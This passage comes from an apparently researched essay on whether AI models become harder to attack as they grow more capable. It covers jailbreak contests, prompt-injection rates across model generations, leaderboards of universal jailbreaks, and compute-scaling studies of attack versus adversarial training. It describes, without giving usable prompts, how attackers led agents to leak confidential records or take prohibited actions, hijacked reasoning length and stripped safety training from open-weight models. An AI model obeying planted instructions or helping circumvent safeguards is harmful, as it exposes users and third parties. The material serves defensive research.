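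Human attackers did better than the automated tests suggested. AI Frontiers describes a prototype that people attacked for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works across a range of forbidden requests. Anthropic then put a version online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to break it. After five days, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

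Other defences produced similar gains. On StrongREJECT, a set of known jailbreaks, the original GPT-4 scored 37% for safety, while OpenAI's later o1-mini and o3-mini scored 72% to 73%. In a contest in late 2024, attackers broke 23 of 25 models. The other two were heavily defended prototypes from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest. A co-founder of Gray Swan also co-wrote the AI Frontiers article. Both results fit the view that resistance comes from deliberate work on defences, but the prototypes, unlike commercial models, didn't have to satisfy millions of customers.

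By 2026, people were arguing about what counted as a jailbreak. In June, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its answer is plausible, given how often jailbreak tests overcount successes.

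### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to break the older system and more than 7 hours to break the newer one, about 40 times as long.

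Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The experts broke the older system with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent inventing it, while the 7 hours include inventing a new one. But AISI's attackers had six more months of practice by the later test, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

The same report found that the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles about every eight months, which means it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. Measured in expert hours, the defences in this pair of systems improved far faster than AI's hacking ability. The two kinds of hours aren't equivalent, and two systems are too few to establish a trend, but this is an exception to the general claim that robustness lags.

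The 40-fold gain doesn't seem to have been repeated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest so far. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final fix, as The Decoder reported.

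The six hours in 2026 and the seven hours in 2025 are hard to compare, because the newer figure is for cyberattacks and the older one is for biology. In 2025, AISI could break some models in about 10 minutes on topics outside biology. If cyber requests were as poorly defended then, six hours would be a large improvement. AISI hasn't published a matched pair of cyber tests that would show whether defenses improved.

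### The 2025 agent security competition

The largest body of evidence on whether capability brings robustness comes from a public contest that Gray Swan ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results.

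The organisers tested 22 language models from eight developers, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Each model acted as an agent in 44 simulated jobs. Each job gave the agent tools and a policy, and gave the attacker a specific violation to cause. For example, one agent had access to medical records, and the attacker had to make it reveal another patient's records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts.

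More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants made every model commit every type of violation at least once. The table shows the share of user sessions in which the attacker succeeded. Direct attacks came from the user in conversation, and indirect attacks were prompt injections.

| Violation | All attacks | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 17.1% | 29.8% | 7.8% |
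| Taking a prohibited action | 15.9% | 36.8% | 4.2% |
| Producing prohibited content | 8.9% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | not tested | 7.0% |
| Any of these | 12.7% | 27.1% | 5.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. This fits the effort argument, since developers had spent years training chatbots to refuse bad requests from users and had only recently started to sell agents that read other people's documents. Indirect attacks may also be harder to resist, because an agent has to use the information in a document while ignoring any instructions in it.

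The overall rate of 12.7% is per session. Only about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and the rate per session is presumably higher because a session could include several attempts. Participants also chose where to spend their time. They had more practice by the end, so the rate for OpenAI's o3, which was added late, may be inflated.

Gray Swan and AISI then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. A single attempt produced a violation for between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already succeeded. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are better evidence, because neither model was in the contest but both were vulnerable to the same attacks.

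Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. One attack could be reused by changing only the request. It caused violations for 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Capability made surprisingly little difference to robustness. o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

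Models that scored higher on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, tended to be somewhat more robust. But the UK AI Security Institute puts $R^2$ at only 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The correlation is about 0.31, and with around twenty models, the true value could easily be zero or twice as large.

A more recent ranking from a security vendor looks similar. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), updated in August, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 97.40 for security and Claude Fable 5 scores 98.01, although their performance scores are 23.7% and 59.9%. Both security scores are close to 100, so the test may be too easy to distinguish between good defences.

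These results count against the idea that robustness improves automatically with capability. They don't prove that spending explains the differences, because developers don't publish what they spend on defences, so outsiders can't compare it with robustness. AISI judges that effort and resources explain most of the differences. That judgement is well informed, because AISI works closely with the companies, but it isn't based on a measurement.

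### Prompt-injection rates across model generations

Anthropic has published attack success rates for several generations of its models. The rates have fallen, though the tests have also changed.

The clearest comparison uses a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan that gives the attacker 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, which replaced it in July 2026, according to The Decoder. That is a drop of almost two-thirds. In coding tasks, 2.09% of adaptive attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic documentation cited by Digital Applied (2026).

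Greater capability doesn't seem to explain these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model isn't more capable overall than Fable 5. Yet Fable 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.8%, slightly worse than Opus 5's. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on this benchmark, at 2.6%. That remained the best result for about six weeks. Differences of less than one percentage point may not mean much, but these results don't suggest that the most capable model is automatically the hardest to attack.

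Attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the attackers' true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, and real attackers wouldn't choose their attacks at random. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Attack success rates also vary a lot with how the agent is used. In February 2026, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards, VentureBeat reported.

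If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so about a fifth of the cases resisted every attempt, and some cases must be far harder to attack than others. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern for jailbreaks. Because of this variation, the success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do.

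The coding results of 0% for Opus 4.6 and, later, 2.09% for Opus 4.8 are weak evidence of a trend because the settings differ. Only comparisons within one test are useful, and those show quick improvement. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 had 64% fewer failures than Opus 4.8, a reduction as large as the gain on OSWorld in all of 2025. Anthropic has a commercial reason to fix this problem and has measured its progress in detail, so this may be close to the most favorable case for the argument that robustness has received too little effort.

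### How far the gains extend

Jailbreak resistance has improved mainly for a few topics and models. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Among the newest models from different developers, jailbreak times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

Some of this results from where developers put their effort. A classifier that screens for biological weapons does nothing about fraud. But the UK AI Security Institute points out that some topics are also easier to defend because they have few innocent uses. Refusing questions about how to enhance a virus inconveniences relatively few people, but security engineers ask many of the same questions as hackers, so a strict filter on cyber topics blocks paying customers. The same amount of effort therefore produces less robustness on some topics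 than on others.

Developers can reduce that drawback by checking who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so users can switch off its filters and cheaply train away its refusals. Soon after Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, researchers removed its safety training for $200 while preserving its general abilities. Developers have made much less progress in protecting open-weight models than closed ones, and spending more on safeguard classifiers can't help if attackers can delete them.

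The broadest comparison of developers so far comes from FAR.AI, Gleave's nonprofit. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They built attacks from widely available components, combining them at random in 1,000 cases and with expert guidance in another 500. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of these areas.

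| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own toolkit. For the last two models they are lower bounds, because nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, the two previous models from those developers.

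All four models came from well-funded developers, so the mathematics of worst cases does not easily explain the differences between them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) credits the best results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. It notes that other developers already use defences against every weakness the test found, and calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology".

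A model's robustness can improve in one area without improving in others. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In every other area, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. They also found more in total on Grok 4.5 when they used random search.

For Claude and GPT, on the other hand, the defences now extend beyond biology. They held in every area FAR.AI tested, at least against attacks of this kind. But the test left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and more determined attackers have had more success. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's documentation, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected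 further testing to find similar ones.

Gleave, who in 2023 knew of no such system that had withstood a well-resourced attack, also co-authored the leaderboard. The two positions are compatible. Spending has made cheap, familiar attacks fail against the best-defended models, and the developers who lag behind could probably match those defences with known methods. The same spending has delayed AISI's experts by hours, and Davies expects attacks to keep getting more sophisticated as the defences improve.

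## Does more compute make language models harder to attack?

Companies keep their spending on defences secret. Scaling experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the attacker's and the defender's compute themselves and measure which side gains.

The three explanations predict different results. If worst-case performance is inherently harder, larger models should be only slightly more robust, and attackers who use more compute should keep finding failures. If robustness has received too little effort, larger models should again be only slightly more robust, but a reasonable amount of compute devoted to defence should make them more so. If the benchmarks create the gap, extra compute should help on tests with clear right answers and appear useless on tests where people disagree about what counts as a failure.

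### Larger models

The first large public study of this kind was *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which Gleave co-authored. It covers two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models share one design and one set of training text, so they differ mainly in size. As classifiers, they range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models are newer and far more capable, and the study used sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

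The researchers trained these models on six tasks with two possible answers each:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful: in which of two conversations is the chatbot more helpful?
- Harmless: in which of two conversations is it more harmless?
- PasswordMatch: do these two passwords match?
- WordLength: which of these two words is longer?

A seventh test used StrongREJECT to check whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful questions.

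Automatic attacks added a short string of text to each input. The attack success rate is the share of a model's originally correct answers that became wrong under attack, so mistakes a weak model makes without an attack don't raise its rate.

Larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not others. On IMDB, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which has about 1,500 times as many parameters. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful.

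StrongREJECT was the exception, where each larger model was harder to attack. Howe and colleagues attributed this to safety training, which the chat models had received but the classifiers had not.

Smaller studies show similarly mixed results. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven chat models and found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, which could still be due to chance with so few models. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The middle size, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the hardest to attack.

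### The cost of an attack

Success rates don't measure how hard the attacker had to work. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how much compute an attack needs to succeed on half of the forbidden requests in HarmBench. The table gives the results, in trillions of operations, for three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model.

| Parameters | Gradient-based attack | Another model rewrites the prompt | Ready-made templates |
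|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much compute against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the smallest. Most of that increase came from running a model about 15 times as large, which the attack has to do repeatedly. The larger model was also harder to break, with the success rate after ten steps falling from 99% to 73%.

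But an attacker can choose the cheapest method, so the template column matters most to someone trying to break the largest model. Templates became only 2.8 times as expensive, and they still worked on 94% of requests within ten attempts.

More training can even make a model easier to attack. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has public versions from four stages of its training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within ten steps.

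| Stage of training | Gradient-based attack | Another model rewrites the prompt | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before any chat training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After learning from example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After learning from people's preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After practice on problems with checkable answers | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model gained most of its resistance to attacks in the first stage of chat training and lost much of it in the later stages. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that rewarding correct answers did little to reinforce refusals. This fits the idea that robustness declines when developers train for other goals.

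But safety training doesn't help against every attack either. In a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, the success rate of rewritten prompts fell from 98% to 75%. The success rate of templates barely changed, and that of the gradient-based attack rose from 36% to 67%. The safety training had used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings a gradient-based attack produces.

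### What attackers gain from more compute

Howe and colleagues found a much cleaner pattern on the attacker's side. Across tasks, model sizes and attacks, more compute raised the success rate smoothly, roughly according to

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the attacker's compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model, task and attack. The left side is the log-odds of success, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by $10^a$. If $a$ is 0.5, for example, an attacker with a 10% success rate reaches 26% with ten times the compute and 53% with a hundred times.

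Larger models usually had a smaller $a$, so attackers gained less from extra compute. Exceptions included WordLength under one attack and Spam under another.

The attacker's skill matters as well as the budget. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak each other in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker.

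If a benchmark keeps the same attacking model for years, newer targets will look increasingly robust as they become more capable than the attacker. Real attackers can switch to newer models too, so their chances of success may not have changed.

### The offence-defence slope

Defenders can also use compute, and Howe and colleagues tested this with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked some of the training examples, then trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary ones.

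On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved, whereas it falls in most robust image classifiers. In one Spam test, adversarial training cut an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10% using 0.001% of the compute spent on pretraining, the model's original training on general text.

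To see whether defenders can keep ahead, the researchers fixed the attack success rate at 2% and measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach it. They plotted this attack compute, $A$, against the compute for adversarial training, $D$, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line with slope $s$ on such a plot means that

$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

where $k$ is a constant for the model. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence doubles the cost of the attack, so if both sides double their spending, the success rate stays at 2%.

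Suppose the slope is 0.5. Quadrupling the defender's compute then only doubles the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, because $4^{0.5} = 2$. If the attacker's compute has also quadrupled, the attacker has twice what a 2% success rate requires and will succeed more often. To make attacks require ten times as much compute, the defender must use a hundred times as much.

The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, so attackers gained whenever both sides increased their compute at the same rate. Howe and colleagues don't prove why, but one likely reason is that the remaining failures get harder for the defender to find. The training procedure needed stronger and stronger attacks in later rounds because the early ones stopped working.

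The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from those used in training. Classifiers that learned to resist text added at the end of an input were less protected when attackers inserted it slightly earlier, although larger models kept most of their resistance. When attackers put the text at the beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted it.

These results support parts of two explanations. The early gains took little compute, which suggests that undefended models are fragile partly because nobody has trained them to resist attacks. The slopes below 1 suggest that worst cases take more and more compute to fix.

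The slope doesn't account for how often each side has to spend on compute. A developer pays for adversarial training once, while the attacks in this study needed new computation for each input. A company facing millions of attackers might therefore spend less than all of them combined, though that advantage matters little if a single successful attack could cause a disaster.

The trend with model size also offers defenders some hope. On the plot, the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, which means that attacks need more compute relative to defence. Building a larger model therefore improves the defender's position, even though each line still has a slope below 1.

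For example, suppose a developer uses ten times as much compute for adversarial training and also switches to a larger model, whose line is four times higher. With a slope of 0.5, the extra training alone means attacks need about 3.2 times as much compute. With the larger model, they need almost 13 times as much, which is more than the tenfold increase in training compute. If lines kept rising like this, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

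Nobody knows whether they will. Gleave's talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024) described an earlier stage of the same research and was less hopeful. Defence cost orders of magnitude more than attack, and Gleave didn't think model size changed the balance much, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. In those earlier results, attack costs rose in proportion to defence spending, a slope of about 1, which was more favourable to defenders than the slopes published later.

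### Letting models think for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. This uses extra compute when the model runs (inference-time compute) but requires no new training.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more compute to reason before answering helps them resist attacks. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text. Attackers could write almost anything in that block to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. When the models reasoned for long enough, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero. The same happened when a web page contained planted instructions.

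The models had received no adversarial training for these tasks, and longer thinking also improves ordinary performance. So at least one way of making models more capable also makes them more robust, although making models larger or training them more doesn't reliably improve robustness.

In tests with harmful requests, o1 models were more robust to 35 known jailbreak techniques when they reasoned for longer. But an attacking program that could devise its own attacks jailbroke them within a few attempts, regardless of how long they reasoned.

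Zaremba and colleagues blame much of this on the test. The program often removed the harmful intent from a request, so the model gave general information that may not have broken any rule. For example, the grader marked one answer as a failure because it described how people had plagiarised academic work in the past. This fits the benchmark explanation, which predicts that extra compute helps when the rules are clear but seems to do nothing when they aren't.

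Human attackers also found o1-preview harder to break when it did more thinking. Forty people attacked it at five levels of thinking without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels. The gain is modest, since doubling the number of attempts wouldn't stop a determined person.

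Later studies of other models found similar limits. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, letting them think for 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With more thinking, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%. It also got better at not revealing secrets contained in its instructions. More thinking hardly changed how the models handled plainly harmful requests.

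More reasoning can help a model recognize a harmful purpose that is hard to spot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on requests whose harmful purpose became clear only when a model combined several pieces of a long text. OpenAI's gpt-oss responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning but produced a smaller gain than going from low to medium. Reasoning probably helps most when a model has the right rule but would otherwise miss that it applies.

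More compute can also make a model easier to attack. If an attacker can read the reasoning, every extra token is another chance for something forbidden to appear in it. When Wu and colleagues counted forbidden material in the reasoning as a failure, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Such failures don't always matter in practice, because a model may mention a planted instruction in its reasoning and then refuse to follow it. But an agent that uses tools while it reasons could act on the instruction before it gives a final answer.

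Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found that o1-mini became much easier to attack when a prompt led it to reason less. They also found that, at a given setting, the longest 5% of reasoning chains ended in failure more often than typical ones. In a study reported by Fortune (2025), attackers raised their success rate from 27% to at least 80% by prolonging a model's reasoning.

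### Thinking helps robust models most

Images were a weak point for o1. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that attacked images fooled the version with vision 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time when it did the most thinking. They suggest that a model can't use reasoning to resist an attack that has already garbled what it sees. Extra thinking should therefore help more when the model was trained on data like the attacked input.

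They tested this on three similar vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. In one experiment, an attacker with full access to the model changed an image until the model misdescribed an object in it. The researchers compared prompts that left out a defensive instruction with prompts that repeated it five times, a crude way to make the model spend more compute. In another experiment, the models classified 200 adversarial images prepared in advance, either answering at once or reasoning first.

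| Adversarial training | Steps to break, no instruction | Steps to break, instruction five times | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |

In the first experiment, the defensive instruction made the heavily trained model about 2.5 times as hard to break but hardly helped the untrained one. With smaller changes to the images, the instruction also helped the lightly trained model, raising the number of steps needed to break it from 18.8 to 27.2. The attacker couldn't break the heavily trained model within 100 steps.

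The results of the second experiment are less clear. Reasoning produced statistically significant gains of 9.5 and 11 points in the two adversarially trained models. The model without adversarial training gained 6.5 points, which fell short of the study's strict threshold for significance. But with 200 images, the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is only six images.

Results from two much larger models without adversarial training support the idea better. On a harder version of the test, reasoning raised the 90-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 27.0% to 27.5% and the 72-billion-parameter model's from 13.0% to 18.0%. A reasoning model with 20 billion parameters gained significantly from long thinking only after the researchers made its image-processing part robust.

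If McDonald and colleagues are right, letting a model think longer adds to the protection it gets from robustness training but can't easily replace that training, at least against strong attacks on images.

### A theorem about capacity

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, July 2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about model size. It studies in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

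In their setting, each task is to predict a number that depends on $d$ inputs and a hidden set of weights. The prompt contains $N$ solved examples with random noise. The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. After ideal training, it does the same calculation as ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits weights to the examples while keeping the weights small.

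The attacker may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to $\rho$. The worst expected error is then at most

$$\text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

plus a small term that shrinks as $N$ grows. Here $m$ measures the model's capacity (the size of each attention head), and $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $N$. The term with $m$ is the penalty when the attacker moves the average task. The term with $\rho^2$ is the penalty when the attacker makes the tasks more varied.

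If the penalty for moving the average dominates, the largest shift a model can tolerate grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, so a model needs four times the capacity $m$ to withstand twice the shift. But more capacity does not reduce the $\rho^2$ term. As $m$ grows, that term eventually dominates, and the guarantee stops improving unless the prompt also contains more examples.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the tasks are linear, the data follow normal distributions, and the model has a single layer of simplified attention. The helpful factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ also comes from an assumption about how a model's sensitivity falls as its attention heads grow. The ridge-regression formula itself doesn't contain $m$. Zhang and colleagues verified their main derivations with a computer proof checker, but that can't show whether the sensitivity assumption fits real language models.

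They also tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave each one a few labelled examples in its prompt, swapped some of the labels, and measured what share they could swap before accuracy fell to 70%. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters tolerated swaps of 44%, 51% and 59% of the labels. The researchers swapped at most half of the labels, so the last two figures are extrapolations. But with four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

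This test also mixes robustness with capability. A model that scores below 70% with correct labels fails the test before anyone attacks it, as many of the weaker models did. That helps explain why ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.90 with measured robustness. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only examples that a model got right before the attack, and they found a much weaker benefit from size.

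### From small classifiers to frontier models

These scaling studies mostly leave out the most capable models, which are the ones people most want to know about. Howe and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. The 2026 studies used even smaller models, and Ehghaghi and colleagues list closed frontier models as an open question.

The classifier results apply most directly to the filters that companies put around their models, since they also classify text, as allowed or forbidden. Adversarial training may well strengthen these filters with little compute. But the main attack in Howe and colleagues' study needed full access to the classifier, which users of a closed system don't have.

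The results from Howe and colleagues apply less directly to chat models. A chat model can fail in far more ways than a spam classifier, and its developer can combine adversarial training with filters, monitoring and account bans. Howe and colleagues tested only adversarial training and left combinations for later work. There is no good reason to expect robustness to improve with compute at the same rate in a frontier system as in a Pythia spam classifier.

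Some evidence from image classifiers suggests that adversarial training can work at a larger scale. Zaremba and colleagues cite an ImageNet classifier with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples, that reached 71% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. This was more than ten points better than earlier work. On CIFAR-10, however, the scaling law predicts very slow gains from extra compute.

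The finding that repeated attempts help attackers seems to extend to frontier models. VentureBeat reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 after one attempt and after 200. If the log-odds of success rose in a straight line between those two figures, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplied the attacker's odds by about 3.4, but two points aren't enough to tell whether the line is straight.

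Newer frontier models also resist attacks better than older ones. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, with safeguards off and thinking on, 50.7% of attack attempts succeeded against browser agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes or how much of their training went into resisting attacks, so the improvement could come from greater scale, better defences or both.

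The same tests don't show a clear benefit from thinking. With safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time when it could think and never when it couldn't. That difference is too small to mean much, but the results show that safeguards can matter far more than thinking time.

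## Does rising accuracy carry over to unfamiliar data?

The scaling studies all involved an attacker, but distribution shift usually doesn't. The new photographs come from another camera, country or hospital, and nobody chose them to fool a particular model. If robustness lags in general, scores on shifted data should also lag behind ordinary accuracy, whereas if those scores keep up, the lag mainly affects worst-case inputs.

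Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, because researchers have run thousands of them on the same shifted test sets.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied one of the mildest possible shifts in data. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and gave online workers the original labelling instructions. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team labelled the images.

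Every model scored lower on the new images. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
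| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

These are large losses for such a small change. The top CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell 2.9 points, which nearly tripled its error rate. Recht and colleagues estimated that the ImageNet loss equaled about five years of progress.

But the models stayed in almost the same order, and their scores fell close to a straight line. On ImageNet, in percent, it was

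$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each one-point gain in accuracy on the old images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.69 points.

The slope shows that the newest models lost the least accuracy, so familiarity with the old test images doesn't explain the drop. Researchers had tuned their models on those images for almost ten years, and if that had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most tuning. Chance can't explain the drop either, since it would move a score on 10,000 images by only about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

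Later research found that people do about equally well on both ImageNet test sets. The new images are harder for classifiers but not noticeably harder for people, so there is a robustness gap. The gap has been shrinking slowly as ordinary accuracy rises.

### Effective robustness

A better classifier will usually do better on shifted data too, even if nobody has tried to make it robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed subtracting the accuracy one would expect anyway. For a model $f$, effective robustness is

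$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ is the trend line for standard models, which converts an ordinary score into the expected shifted score. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

For example, one version of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on the rebuilt test. The formula from Recht and colleagues predicts $1.11 \times 63.4 - 20.2 = 50.2\%$ on the rebuilt test. CLIP's effective robustness is therefore about 5.8 points. (Taori and colleagues fitted their line in log-odds, which would give a slightly different figure.)

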